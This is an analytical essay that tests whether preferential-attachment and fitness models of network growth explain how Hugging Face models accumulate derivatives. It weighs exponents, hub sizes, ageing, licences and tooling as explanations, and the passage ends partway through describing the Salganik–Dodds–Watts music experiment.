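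Barrat and colleagues call their result a "microscopic explanation" of attachment by degree, which seems to overstate it a little. In their model, a preference for well-connected nodes follows from a preference for strong ones, but newcomers must still choose in proportion to strength across the whole network. Other models need weaker assumptions. In one by Krapivsky and Redner, which Mark Newman describes in his 2003 review *The structure and function of complex networks*, a newcomer lands on a random node and then, with some probability, moves to a node that the first one links to. A node with 100 incoming links can be reached by 100 such moves, so popular nodes attract more newcomers even though no newcomer compares their popularity. *Local network growth* (2026) analyses a similar process and finds that the exponent approaches 2 as newcomers follow more links before starting again at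 a random node.

### The weights of individual links

A link gains weight whenever a newcomer joins either of its ends. The same cancellation applies as before, since a popular node has more newcomers but divides each $\delta$ among more links. On average, a link's weight therefore depends only on its age. If the link formed at time $t_{ij}$, its weight is

$$w_{ij}(t) = \left(\frac{t}{t_{ij}}\right)^{\frac{\delta}{\delta+1}},$$

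and link weights follow a power law with exponent $2 + 1/\delta$.

This exponent is much more sensitive to $\delta$ than $\gamma$ is. As $\delta$ rises from 0.5 to 2, it falls from 4 to 2.5, while $\gamma$ falls only from 2.5 to 2.2. So if the network's weights can be measured, they would give a better estimate of $\delta$ than link counts would.

The heaviest links connect the oldest nodes, because a link can't be older than the younger of its two nodes. A hub's links therefore have an average weight of about $2\delta + 1$, compared with $1 + \delta$ over the whole network.

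### What the model assumes

Links are symmetric, so a link's weight counts equally for both of its ends. Without this assumption, A would have gained no weight when the newcomer joined B in the example. Barrat and colleagues cover networks with one-way links in a separate paper.

Weights also keep changing as long as the network grows. Barthélemy, Barrat and colleagues point out in *Characterization and Modeling of weighted networks* that links in earlier weighted models kept their initial weights. In the 2004 model, a link can gain weight but never lose it, and no link or node disappears.

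Weighted preferential attachment produces a power law only if the chance of attachment is strictly proportional to strength, at least for strong nodes. Albert and Barabási's review *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* (2002) covers unweighted networks in which the chance is instead proportional to $k^{\alpha}$, where $k$ is the number of links a node has. If $\alpha$ is below 1 there is no power law, and if it is above 2 nearly all links go to a single node. Researchers estimated $\alpha$ by recording how many links each node had at one date and how many it gained over the following period. They got about 1 for citations and the internet, but only about 0.8 for film actors and for co-authors in neuroscience.

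Nodes differ only in arrival time and do not age, so an old node is as likely to attract a new link as a young one of the same strength. An old node's share of new links shrinks as the network grows, by about two-thirds for every hundredfold growth if $\delta = 1$. But younger nodes' shares shrink in the same way, so on average none of them overtakes it.

Under these models, whatever comes first should therefore gain a large and permanent advantage, almost regardless of quality. *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* (2008) found such an advantage in citation data from several fields, often of about the predicted size and duration. According to Newman's review, however, Adamic and Huberman found no correlation between a website's age and its number of links.

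*Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) tested the prediction by comparing the citations of Barabási and Albert's own paper with those of 692 later papers that have "scale-free networks" in their titles. The original had 9.78 times as many citations as the trend among the later papers suggests, and Simon's model predicted a factor of 9.46. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the predicted factor is one divided by an estimated rate of $0.11 \pm 0.09$, so any factor from about 5 to 50 would have been compatible with the model.

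### Two extensions by the same authors

In their longer paper, Barrat and colleagues let $\delta_i$ differ from node to node. A high $\delta_i$ does not help a node attract its first newcomer, but it makes each later one add more to the node's total link weight, and the advantage compounds. This is similar to fitness in other growth models, except that fitness makes a node more attractive from the start.

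A later node can now overtake an older one. If the values of $\delta_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the model's formulas give strength growing roughly as $t^{0.5}$ for a node with $\delta_i = 0$ and as $t^{0.93}$ for one with $\delta_i = 2$. If the tenth node to join has $\delta_i = 0$ and the hundredth has $\delta_i = 2$, the hundredth would overtake the tenth when the network reaches about 1,400 nodes. Some later nodes also overtook earlier ones in simulations.

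The other extension makes reinforcement non-linear by increasing the extra weight $\delta$ with the strength of the node that the newcomer joins, up to a cap that prevents runaway growth. Barrat and colleagues could not solve this version with equations, so they simulated networks of 5,000 nodes. Even with a base $\delta$ of 0.1, strong enough non-linearity gave the distribution of links per node an exponent of about 2.33, compared with 2.83 if $\delta$ were constant. Strength also grew faster than the number of links $k$, roughly as $k^{1.3}$ in the most non-linear case, so attachment by strength was no longer equivalent to attachment by degree.

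## Does weighted attachment fit the lineage graph?

In the 2004 model, links gain weight as the network grows. On Hugging Face, an uploader records a parent link once, when publishing the derivative, and the link never changes. Applying the model therefore requires first deciding what could count as a link's weight.

### What could count as weight

One possible weight for a link from a parent to a child is the number of models it leads to, counting the child and all its descendants. In the Granite 3.1 tree, the root's links to its two fine-tunes with descendants would have a combined weight of 130, and its other 16 links would weigh 1 each.

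These weights grow when someone copies a model. The link between the copied model and its parent gains 1, and so does every link above it, up to the root. The weighted attachment model's reinforcement step instead divides δ among all the chosen node's links, including those to its existing children. In the lineage graph, links to existing children gain nothing, and links between distant ancestors gain as much as the link to the parent. If a newcomer copies a root, no existing link gains weight. About 79% of the fine-tunes that Laufer and colleagues counted came from a model with no recorded fine-tuning parent, so for most newcomers δ would be zero.

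Another candidate is the derivative's download count. Horwitz and colleagues propose a similar measure of a model's influence: the model's downloads plus those of all its descendants. For half of the models with derivatives, the descendants' downloads exceed the model's own.

Downloads change over time, as link weights should, but new derivatives cause little of that change. A developer who fine-tunes a model has to download it, which adds 1 to the weight of the link between that model and its parent. This gives nobody a reason to download the model's other derivatives, and a better quantization may well draw users away from an older one. The data are also poor because Hugging Face publishes only running totals. For *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) had to start recording daily figures themselves in September 2024.

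The model makes the most sense if the nodes are developers and model families instead of repositories. A link connects a developer to a family such as Qwen, and its weight is the number of Qwen derivatives that developer has made. When a new developer adopts Qwen, δ is the number of extra derivatives that existing Qwen developers make as a result, perhaps because the newcomer has published a useful training script. This resembles the scientific collaboration example, for which Barrat and colleagues expected δ to be below 1.

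This version has problems too. It requires merging repositories into families, and Hugging Face's *hf derivatives monthly* lists 271 base models for Qwen alone. Newcomers in the 2004 model can attach to any node, but a developer can't make a derivative of another developer. A new family also starts with no links, so its strength is zero and it could never attract its first user. The measured exponent comes from a graph of repositories, so it can't be used to test a model of families.

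Reinforcement therefore has a clear meaning only in a network that nobody has measured. In the repository graph, δ is just an adjustable number. The model's formulas are still worth testing there, but a good fit would support Price's unweighted rule with a low starting attractiveness equally well.

### The exponent is slightly too low

Neither weighted attachment nor Price's rule can produce the exponent of 1.92 that Wei and colleagues fitted. Setting $(4\delta+3)/(2\delta+1)$ equal to 1.92 gives $\delta = -6.75$, so each new link would have to remove weight from the links around it. Price's formula, $2 + a/m$, would need a negative starting attractiveness, $a$. However, 1.92 is only 0.08 below 2, the lower limit of both formulas, and both describe the far tail of a very large network.

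The fitting range can account for much of the gap. The fit starts at five derivatives, and at such small numbers Price's rule doesn't yet give a clean power law. If every newcomer has one parent and $a$ is close to zero, the share of models with $k$ derivatives is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{k(k+1)}.$$

For large $k$ this is a power law with exponent 2, but it falls more slowly for small $k$. Models with six derivatives are 0.714 times as common as models with five, compared with 0.694 under an exact power law. The usual maximum-likelihood method, which picks the exponent that makes the data most probable, would give about 1.95 for this curve if the fit started at five derivatives.

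That is the lowest value this effect can produce, and the number of models without derivatives suggests that the real effect is smaller. The calculation depends on what Wei and colleagues mean by their 61,386 "base models", which are probably all the models with at least one derivative, not just the roots. The four kinds of derivative add up to 653,042, which leaves about 32,100 of the 685,139 models without a parent. Adding the 29,286 models with both a parent and derivatives gives 61,383, almost exactly the reported 61,386. On that reading, there are about 20 derivatives per root rather than ten, and 91% of models have no derivatives.

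Under Price's rule with one parent per newcomer, the childless share settles at $(1+a)/(1+2a)$. A share of 91% requires $a \approx 0.11$, which corresponds to a δ of about 4. The exponent would then be 2.11 in the far tail and about 2.03 in a fit that starts at five, which leaves a difference of 0.11 in the exponent unexplained. Sampling error is too small to explain it. Judging by the total number of links, the fitted range probably contains around 11,000 models, which would give a standard error of about 0.01.

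Bulk uploads are a more promising explanation. One account on Hugging Face has 411 models, and the ten most recent all have names containing "Qwen1.5-1.8B" followed by a ten-digit number. Four of those ten date from the same day in September 2024. The name of tundao's adapter, *Qwen-Qwen1.5-1.8B-1718155158*, follows the same pattern, so the two accounts may have used the same script.

In an attachment model, every link is a separate choice. If one person's decision creates 400 links, an obscure base model can jump into the tail, which flattens the tail and lowers the exponent. Horwitz and colleagues found that developers often upload many versions of one experiment, each trained from the same parent with slightly different settings. Developers also upload successive checkpoints from a single training run, but these form a chain in which each model has one derivative, too few to fall within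 the fitted range. Counting each developer only once per base model and refitting the exponent would show how much bulk uploads affect it.

Two other departures from the model seem to work in the wrong direction, because both make the tail steeper. The real graph is finite, which limits the size of the largest hubs. Root models arrive without a parent, which lowers $m$, the average number of links per newcomer, and so raises the exponent $2 + a/m$. The second effect is tiny because merges with several parents bring the average back to 0.997.

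If the exponent really is below 2, the average number of derivatives per potential base model must rise as the graph grows. That could happen if derivatives multiply faster than the models people consider copying. Suppose there are $n$ such models, the number of derivatives grows as $n^{1+\theta}$, and newcomers choose in proportion to in-degree after each base model gets a small start. The exponent is then

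$$1 + \frac{1}{1+\theta}.$$

A value of 1.92 requires $\theta \approx 0.09$, which means the number of derivatives grows about 12-fold for every tenfold increase in potential base models. This seems quite possible because adapters are now cheap to train. Attachment would then be proportional after all, but the 2004 model's assumption of steady growth would be wrong.

### What a power-law fit can show

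Wei and colleagues describe the in-degree distribution as broadly consistent with a power law and report a fit distance of 0.0198. This is presumably the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which would mean that the fitted and observed cumulative shares differ by at most about two percentage points.

The distance of 0.0198 is small enough for a power law to describe the data roughly, but probably too large for the data to follow one exactly. If 11,000 models were drawn from a true power law, the distance would exceed 0.013 less than one time in twenty. The estimate of 11,000 is rough, but 0.0198 would be suspiciously large for any sample above about 4,700.

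Wei and colleagues give no error bar or p-value and don't compare the power law with other distributions. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2009), Clauset, Shalizi and Newman recommend calculating a p-value and making this comparison. To get the p-value, they generate many artificial datasets from the fitted power law and check how often these fit a power law worse than the real data does. They then compare the power law with alternatives such as the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the in-degree follows a bell curve. Over a limited range, a power law and a log-normal can look almost identical on a graph.

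In *Scale-free networks are rare* (2019), Broido and Clauset examined nearly 1,000 networks from many fields and found that a log-normal distribution fitted most of them as well as or better than a power law. A log-normal can arise when each model's popularity grows by random percentages, even if new developers ignore how many derivatives a model already has.

Even if a power law clearly fit the data better than the alternatives, that wouldn't identify the cause. The absence of a power law wouldn't rule out preferential attachment either, since *Estimating the dynamics of kernel-based evolving networks* found that preferential attachment can be present in a network without a power-law distribution. The exponent can therefore be evidence against a particular version of the model, but it can't show that developers choose base models by popularity.

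### The size of the largest hubs

The model also predicts the size of the largest hubs. For a network of 685,139 nodes with $m = 1$, the averaged equations give the oldest node about 830 links if $\delta = 0$, 7,900 if $\delta = 1$ and 20,300 if $\delta = 5$. The last figure, about 3% of all links, is close to the maximum the equations allow. With a larger $\delta$, the oldest node gains strength mostly through its neighbours and attracts fewer new links itself.

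These equations treat growth as smooth, which works badly for the first few nodes. If $\delta = 5$, a node that starts with a strength of 1 jumps to 7 when it gets its next link. Starting with two linked nodes and adding up their expected gains one new node at a time gives much larger averages.

| δ | Oldest node, averaged equations | Each starting node, step by step | Share of all links, step by step |
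|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 830 | 930 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 7,900 | 15,500 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 20,300 | 118,000 | 17% |

Single runs would vary widely around the step-by-step averages, because a node that happens to get two or three early links keeps its advantage. The comparison with real hubs is therefore useful only for orders of magnitude.

Hugging Face's *Base model explorer* lists the models with the most direct derivatives. The page has no date, but its total of about 887,000 models suggests 2024. Of those, 336,632 had a recorded parent. The top model had 34,050 direct derivatives, about 10% of the models with a recorded parent, and the next had 31,331. The top six together had 39%.

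With $\delta = 0$, a starting node in a network of that size would have about 650 links on average, about a fiftieth of the real figure. The original Barabási–Albert model is therefore very hard to reconcile with the data. With $\delta = 3$, the average is about 38,000, which is close to the real figure.

However, bulk uploads of adapters may have inflated the largest in-degrees. Laufer and colleagues' data on fine-tunes alone don't give the largest in-degree directly, but they do bound it. They include about 120 million sibling pairs and 193 billion sibling triples. A model with $n$ fine-tunes contributes $(n-2)/3$ times as many triples as pairs, so at least one model must have at least about 4,800 fine-tunes to give the observed ratio. No model can have more than about 10,500, because it alone would exceed the total number of triples.

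The largest hub therefore had between 2.5% and 5.5% of the 191,072 fine-tuning links. A share that size would require a δ of roughly 0.9 to 1.5, well below the 3 that fits the explorer's data. Both results are evidence for some reinforcement, or an equivalently low starting attractiveness, but they imply different amounts.

The ages of the hubs are harder to explain than their sizes. FLUX.1-dev, the model with the most children in Laufer and colleagues' 2025 data, appeared only on 31 July 2024, according to a table of model metadata on Hugging Face. Even if the graph had grown tenfold since then, a new node with $\delta = 1$ would have attracted one or two derivatives on average. A lucky node might have attracted a few dozen, but it would have been very unlikely to attract the most on the site.

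### Measuring the attachment rule directly

A more direct test would compare each model's in-degree on one date with the number of derivatives it gains over, say, the next month. Researchers have done this for citations and film actors. Jeong, Néda and Barabási used this approach in *Measuring preferential attachment in evolving networks* (2003), adding up the gains from low to high degree to reduce noise.

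*PAFit* (2015), by Pham, Sheridan and Shimodaira, uses the network's whole recorded history instead of one interval. It estimates a separate attractiveness $A_k$ for each number of links $k$, without assuming that $A_k$ is linear in $k$ or a power of $k$. *Choosing to Grow a Graph* (2018) explains the basic comparison, which is between the nodes that newcomers choose and all the nodes they could have chosen. If a quarter of newcomers choose models with 50 derivatives, that is much stronger evidence of a preference when such models are rare than when they are common. The method in *Nonparametric estimation of the preferential attachment function from one network snapshot* (2021) needs no growth history.

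No published estimate of this kind seems to exist for model lineages. Bhandari and colleagues come close, but they assume attachment instead of testing it. They fit the number of fine-tunes $c$ that a model has $t$ months after release with a formula from research on scientific citations:

$$c = m\left(e^{\lambda\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)} - 1\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\lambda$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are fitted separately for each base model. Differentiating the formula gives a growth rate proportional to $c + m$, and they set $m = 1$. This is Price's rule with $a = 1$, multiplied by a factor that depends on the model's quality and age. A good fit is therefore compatible with preferential attachment, but three adjustable numbers per model could also fit many curves that arose in some other way.

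Horwitz and colleagues tested Price's model as a way to guess missing parents. They revealed 10% of the links in each of three model families and used several methods to predict the rest. Always choosing the largest hub did better than Price's model in all three families.

| Family | Random choice | Price's model | Always the largest hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.0% | 2.3% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.7% | 5.1% | 25.0% |
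| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.8% | 8.5% | 36.8% |

These results are weaker evidence against attachment than they seem, because Price's model picks parents at random, with higher odds for popular ones, and would often pick the wrong parent even if its odds were exactly right. If 15% of models descend from the largest hub, a method that picks that hub 15% of the time correctly matches only 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2.3%, of models to that hub. Price's model also scored 2.3% on the Qwen family. For the other two families, the same calculation gives 6.3% and 13.5%, somewhat above the model's actual scores, so it probably gave the main hub too little weight there.

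Public data make a proper estimate feasible. The Hugging Face metadata table lists each model's creation time and any recorded parent, up to 11 March 2025. Horwitz and colleagues found that the parent was older than the child in 99.73% of recorded pairs, so the times are mostly reliable. But models from before March 2022 all have the same recorded creation date, and some parents have disappeared. One deleted copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 left 3,038 derivatives pointing to a missing page.

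The analysis would also have to exclude models that hardly anyone would choose as a parent, such as quantized models, 99.41% of which have no derivatives. Including them would make unpopular models look less attractive than they are. The analysis would need to account for age as well. In a network of physics citations, *Estimating the dynamics of kernel-based evolving networks* found that the chance of a new citation rose with existing citations to the power 0.85, or 1.14 after adjusting for the papers' ages. Popular papers tend to be older, and the chance of being cited declines with age, so ignoring age had hidden part of the preference for popularity. The same could easily happen with AI models, which go out of date much faster than physics papers.

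An estimate from a young network may not hold as the network grows, either, so a result for 2023 might not apply in 2026. *Identifying time dependence in network growth* (2020) describes a growth rule that looks like linear attachment at 1,000 nodes but clearly favours hubs more strongly at a million.

All these methods measure attachment by in-degree, so they can't detect reinforcement. Detecting it would require comparing base models of similar age with the same number of direct derivatives. If reinforcement is real, models whose derivatives have recently attracted many derivatives of their own should gain more new direct derivatives than models whose derivatives have attracted none. If the two groups grow at the same rate, Price's simpler rule is enough.

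## Other explanations: quality, recency, range and tools

Preferential attachment is worst at explaining changes of leader. Mistral's models attracted most new derivatives at the start of 2024, then Meta's Llama took the lead, and then Alibaba's Qwen. In the basic attachment models, the oldest nodes keep the most links, and a younger node can pass them only by chance.

The lead also changed too fast for the 2004 model to explain. In that model, an old node's share of new links shrinks in proportion to $t^{\beta-1}$ as the network grows. Meta's share fell to a quarter of its peak between August 2024 and February 2026. A fall that large would require the network to grow 16-fold if δ = 0 and 256-fold if δ = 1, but the number of models on Hugging Face only about tripled. The comparison is rough because Meta's share covers many models, but Meta also released new ones during that period, which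 should have slowed the fall.

### Fitness

In 2001, Bianconi and Barabási, in *Competition and multiscaling in evolving networks*, gave each node a fixed fitness $\eta_i$, which stands for whatever makes it attractive apart from its existing links. A newcomer picks node $i$ with probability

$$\Pi_i = \frac{\eta_i k_i}{\sum_j \eta_j k_j},$$

where $k_i$ is the node's number of links. A node that joined at time $t_0$ then grows in proportion to $(t/t_0)^{\eta_i/C}$, where the constant $C$ depends on how fitness varies across the network. If all nodes are equally fit, this is the original Barabási–Albert model. If fitness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, $C$ is about 1.255.

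A late node can now overtake an early one. Suppose the tenth node to join has a fitness of 0.5 and the thousandth has a fitness of 1. The later node's growth exponent is twice as large, so it catches up when the network reaches 100,000 nodes. Both then have about 39 times the links they started with.

When fitness is uniformly distributed, the power-law exponent falls from 3 to about 2.26. Bianconi and Barabási confirmed this by simulating a million nodes. Most other fitness distributions also produce an approximate power law, according to *Evolving Networks Created by Preferential Attachment and Decay* (2026). The shape of the in-degree distribution therefore can't show whether hubs are fitter or merely older.

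Fitness makes a change of leader possible, but in this form it is still too slow to explain the quick rise of FLUX.1-dev. $C$ is always larger than the highest fitness, so no node's links can grow at a faster rate than the network itself. A node that starts with one link would still have fewer than ten after the network had grown tenfold.

One possibility is that a few nodes are far fitter than the rest. In that case, the formula for $C$ breaks down and these "supercritical" nodes eventually take a large share of all links, as *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* (2018) explains. The other possibility, which seems more realistic for AI models, is that some nodes start with an audience. When a well-known company releases a model, thousands of developers hear about it that day, before anyone has made a derivative. Multiplying fitness by the number of existing links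 doesn't account for this initial audience.

### Ageing

Sergey Dorogovtsev and José Mendes had added ageing to the attachment rule in 2000. In their version, the chance of attracting a link is proportional to

$$k_i\,\tau_i^{-\nu},$$

where $\tau_i$ is the node's age and $\nu$ sets how fast its appeal fades. With $\nu = 1$, a model ten times as old as another needs ten times as many links to be equally attractive.

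Ageing produces turnover even when base models are equal in quality, but it also weakens the hubs. The power-law exponent is 3 without ageing and rises without limit as the strength of ageing, $\nu$, approaches 1. Above 1 there is no power law. The exponent measured on Hugging Face is 1.92, so ageing alone moves the predicted exponent further from the data. To restore the hubs, some base models would also have to be much fitter than others or start with much larger audiences.

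### A model with both

Bhandari and colleagues fit fine-tune counts with a citation formula that combines preferential attachment, fitness and ageing. The formula has three parameters for each base model: relative fitness $\lambda$; immediacy $\mu$, which sets how soon interest peaks; and longevity $\sigma$, which sets how slowly interest fades. The number of fine-tunes levels off at $e^{\lambda} - 1$, which is about 147 for a fitness of 5 and about 22,000 for a fitness of 10.

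They collected data through Hugging Face's API, identified fine-tunes by their tags and names, and counted them by month after the base model's release. They left out GPT-2, BERT and other models that existed long before their recorded upload date. Of the 4,121 base models they analysed, 52 accounted for 80% of all fine-tunes.

Bhandari and colleagues report that most models fit well, with a minority of outliers. However, of the fits they publish for the 50 most fine-tuned models, ten failed outright. All ten have exactly the same parameter values (0.5, 2.0 and 0.5), which look like the fitting software's starting guesses. Another ten have a fitness above 30,000. Bhandari and colleagues interpret some of these as signs of rapid adoption, but they imply a long-run total of more than $e^{30{,}000}$ fine-tunes, which is meaningless. The software probably found three values that together matched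 the curve over the observed months, although none can be interpreted separately.

Short data histories explain the outright failures more simply than the irregular growth that Bhandari and colleagues suggest. The failures include models from Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, Phi-3.5 and Qwen2.5, all released between July and September 2024. Data collection ended on 18 February 2025, according to the project's website, so each model had at most about seven monthly counts. No model in the list released after June 2024 has a successful fit. This is a serious weakness in a forecasting method, since people most want forecasts for new models.

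Later data also allow a check on two of the forecasts. The first model listed is Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model from February 2024, with $\lambda = 21.2$, $\sigma = 3.9$ and $\mu$ close to zero. The paper measures time in months, but with that unit these values would give 6.4 million fine-tunes after a year, more than twice the number of models on the whole site. If time is in years, they give about 41,000 after one year, similar to the largest hubs in Hugging Face's base model explorer. But they also give 182,000 after two years, and the entire Qwen family had only about 113,000 derivatives at the start of 2026.

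In the other forecast, Bhandari and colleagues used 20 days of data to predict that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. In Lambert and Brand's data, it had 24.8 million in May 2026, more than a year later.

A deeper problem with using such fits as evidence for fitness is that $\lambda$ is estimated from the same counts it is supposed to explain. A popular model therefore gets a high fitness whether people chose it for its quality, its fame or its convenience. The fitness of the second model in the list, Qwen1.5-1.8B, may not even reflect many people's choices, because the model also appears in the names of the bulk-uploaded adapters. A proper test would need a measure of quality from before anyone had built on the model, such as its benchmark scores on release day.

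### How quickly base models go out of date

Better evidence of ageing comes from growth curves. Laufer and colleagues plotted the size of the ten largest model families over time and found S-shaped curves, in which growth eventually levels off. Under preferential attachment without ageing, the curves should not level off. If the site grows exponentially, an old hub should too, only more slowly.

The S-shaped curve doesn't rule out preferential attachment early on. Product adoption follows a similar curve when people adopt a product because others have, and growth slows once few potential users remain. Model families don't run out of potential developers in the same way, so their growth probably levelled off because developers moved to newer families.

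Hugging Face's spring survey gives a mean engagement of about six weeks, a figure taken from Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025). *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* collected the public discussions attached to 1.12 million models up to December 2024 and found a mean of 43.49 days. This figure covers comments and proposed changes to a model's files, not fine-tunes or use.

The 43-day mean also reflects very little discussion. Only 8.5% of the models had any comments or proposed changes, and those had fewer than two participants on average. For many of them, 43 days may be little more than the time between one person's question and another's answer. The data end while many discussions were still new, which lowers the mean. Model releases were about 15 times as frequent in the last three months of the study as in the first three, so a large share of the models were young.

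Choksi and colleagues report two other results about ageing. Among models with at least ten contributors, discussion declined more sharply where more people had taken part, the opposite of what one would expect if popularity sustained itself. And people who used MLX, Apple's software for running models on Apple chips, moved their discussions from each release to the next. Choksi and colleagues call such communities nomadic and compare the pattern to an open-source software project whose users all leave for a rival version every 50 days.

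Recency alone does not explain adoption. Mistral kept releasing models after 2024, and Google released Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, but Lambert and Brand describe adoption of both companies' models as stagnant relative to Qwen's.

### The Model Disruption Index

Wei and colleagues compared a model's new derivatives with its parent's, and their result might seem to be evidence that, by contrast, early leads persist. The average score, which they call the Model Disruption Index, was −0.53. They conclude from this that the community is strongly path-dependent, meaning that early events constrain later choices.

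But the index is largely another measure of how concentrated derivatives are, because a child of a hub gets a low score almost automatically. Only a merge can have both models as parents, so the score depends almost entirely on how new derivatives divide between parent and child. If developers choose models in proportion to their existing derivatives, a child with 10 derivatives whose parent has 1,000 has an expected score of −0.98, even if it is just as good as the parent.

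The results by model size illustrate this. The median score was −0.9636 for models below a billion parameters, −0.9259 for those between one and ten billion, and −0.8 for larger ones. A model with one derivative would get exactly these scores if its parent had 54, 26 or 9 derivatives, respectively. Wei and colleagues cautiously conclude that larger models are more likely to disrupt. But large models are expensive to modify, so their parents presumably attract fewer derivatives, which alone would raise the score.

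Scores of 0 and 1 are also ambiguous. Wei and colleagues interpret a small peak at 0 as divided opinion among developers. But a model also scores 0 if neither it nor its parent gained any derivatives in the 90-day window, because the formula includes a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Empty windows would also explain why the peak shrank when the researchers used longer windows. A model needs only one derivative to score 1, provided its parent gets none, so a chain of checkpoints from a single training run could count as a series of "disruptive" models.

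Wei and colleagues also found that the score tends to rise with in-degree, and their trend line crosses zero at an in-degree of about 149. This rise is also partly automatic, because every new derivative of a child model raises both its in-degree and its score. A child with more than about 149 derivatives has enough to compete with a typical parent.

Comparing each score with the one that preferential attachment predicts could make the index more useful. For each new derivative of either the parent or the child, the two models' in-degrees at that moment would give the predicted chance of choosing the child. Children that consistently did better than predicted would be evidence of fitness or of ageing in their parents.

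Even then, the index would miss the most important changes, because it covers only models with a recorded parent. Qwen3 has no recorded link to Qwen2 or Llama, so no score reflects a developer's move from one root to another, such as from Llama to Qwen.

### Benchmarks and model sizes

Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* gives benchmark performance as the main reason developers adopted Chinese models, and treats licences, sizes, documentation and contact with developers as secondary. On Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which is which, the best Chinese open model passed the best American one in December 2024. Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in performance can create a large lead in adoption, because users pick the best model by default.

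That may explain China's lead, but not Qwen's. DeepSeek V3, which has several hundred billion parameters, put China ahead on Arena. DeepSeek accounts for 47% of downloads among models above 250 billion parameters, yet all Chinese companies other than Alibaba combined attracted only about 1% of new derivatives in February 2026. OpenAI's larger open model, GPT-OSS 120B, came close to the top of another benchmark index in 2025 and had exceptionally high downloads for its size. But OpenAI was not among the five organisations Interconnects names as the main sources of fine-tunes, though its models had been out for only a few months.

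The obvious difference between developers is the size of their models. A good consumer graphics card can train an adapter for a quantized model with seven billion parameters, while a model with 600 billion needs 1,200 gigabytes of memory just to hold its weights at 16 bits each. Qwen3 alone includes 66 models, several of them below ten billion parameters. Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai release almost nothing below 70 billion, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), an automatically drafted summary of the summer survey.

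So the relevant quality is probably performance at a size people can afford to modify. Companies may care more about which model is best overall. Interconnects gives the example of Composer, a coding model that the software company Cursor made by fine-tuning a large Chinese model. But companies often keep such derivatives private, so they rarely appear in the lineage graph.

### Licences

According to The AI Wire, the summer survey attributes Qwen's position to regular releases, a wide range of sizes and the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Llama 3's licence is stricter: it bars companies with more than 700 million monthly users from commercial use, forbids training other models on its outputs, and requires derivatives to have "Llama 3" in their names. Users also had to give Meta personal information before downloading the model, and Choksi and colleagues found long discussions full of complaints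 from people whose requests Meta had rejected.

These restrictions probably led to fewer derivatives of Meta's models, but they can't have been decisive, because Llama overtook Mistral even though Mistral 7B also had an Apache 2.0 licence.

Many individual developers seem not to take licences very seriously. When Meta rejected their requests for model weights, some users pointed each other to copies that other people had uploaded. Laufer and colleagues found that parent and child models had different licences in 15% of 320,065 pairs. The child's licence was usually more permissive, and the change sometimes appeared to violate the parent's terms. Companies with legal departments are likely to be more careful, so a permissive licence may affect commercial use more than public derivatives.

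### Tools and accumulated work

Some of a base model's advantages come from its users. Alibaba published only 54 of the 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to the GGUF format for personal computers, according to The AI Wire. Unsloth's ready-to-fine-tune copies also help, because they save developers some of the preparation. If popular models get more such copies, and the copies attract more developers, popularity reinforces itself.

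Tutorials and research comparisons should work in the same way. A popular model has more guides, and beginners use the model in the guide they follow. A researcher who wants to compare a new training method with earlier results needs the base model that the earlier papers used, even if a better one has since come out. Both effects are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured either for open-weight models.

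Only advantages that grow with use count as cumulative advantage, the mechanism behind preferential attachment. A good benchmark score also attracts developers, but it doesn't rise as more of them use the model.

| Cause | Does it grow as more people use the model? |
|---|---|
| Performance at a given size | no |
| Range of sizes | no |
| Licence and access rules | no |
| Being new | no, it fades with time |
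| Community conversions and fine-tuning copies | yes |
| Tutorials and example scripts | yes |
| Earlier results to compare with | yes |

The first two rows are less clear-cut for a company's whole family of models. Qwen's success may have persuaded Alibaba to invest in better models and more sizes, so traits that are fixed for each model could still be part of a cumulative advantage for the family.

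Many of the tools also work with any base model. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the online forum r/LocalLLaMA, found that tools such as llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, outlast the models people run with them. A developer can often switch bases by changing a line in a script and training again on the same data, and the old adapter is easy to replace. This limits how strongly accumulated work ties developers to one base model, and helps explain how Qwen could replace Llama so quickly.

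### The best case for attachment

Old models still dominate downloads. In the summer survey, 13 of the 25 most downloaded models dated from 2022 and none from 2026. Some of those 13 are probably older, since recorded creation dates go back only to March 2022. One older model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns text into lists of numbers for search engines, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months.

But most of these downloads are probably not new choices. theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm, attributes the pattern to small, stable models that companies have already built into their systems. Such downloads show that companies are still using a model, while preferential attachment is about which models newcomers choose.

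New derivatives are better evidence because someone has to choose a base for each one. From May 2025 to March 2026, Llama and Gemma each still accounted for about 10% of new derivatives despite few new releases, which Lambert and Brand say was substantially more than any other family except Qwen. Interconnects describes Llama as no longer updated or supported by Meta. If developers chose bases only for their benchmark scores and recency, Llama's share should have fallen to almost nothing. Existing tutorials, scripts and research results are a natural explanation for why it didn't.

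Habit is another possible explanation. A developer who already has a working Llama setup may keep producing Llama derivatives without attracting anyone else to the model. Separating habit from preferential attachment would require counting how many new derivatives come from accounts that had never used Llama before. If these newcomers choose Llama only as often as its age and quality would predict, the apparent preferential attachment comes from existing users continuing to use it.

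The evidence suggests that quality, size range and recency determine which model family leads, while cumulative advantage slows the previous leader's decline. This fits what happened to Llama, whose share fell rapidly but did not disappear. How much each factor matters is guesswork, because popularity and quality almost always occur together.

### An experiment that could separate them

In an experiment published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts separated popularity from quality in music. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. One group saw only the songs. The others were divided at random among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

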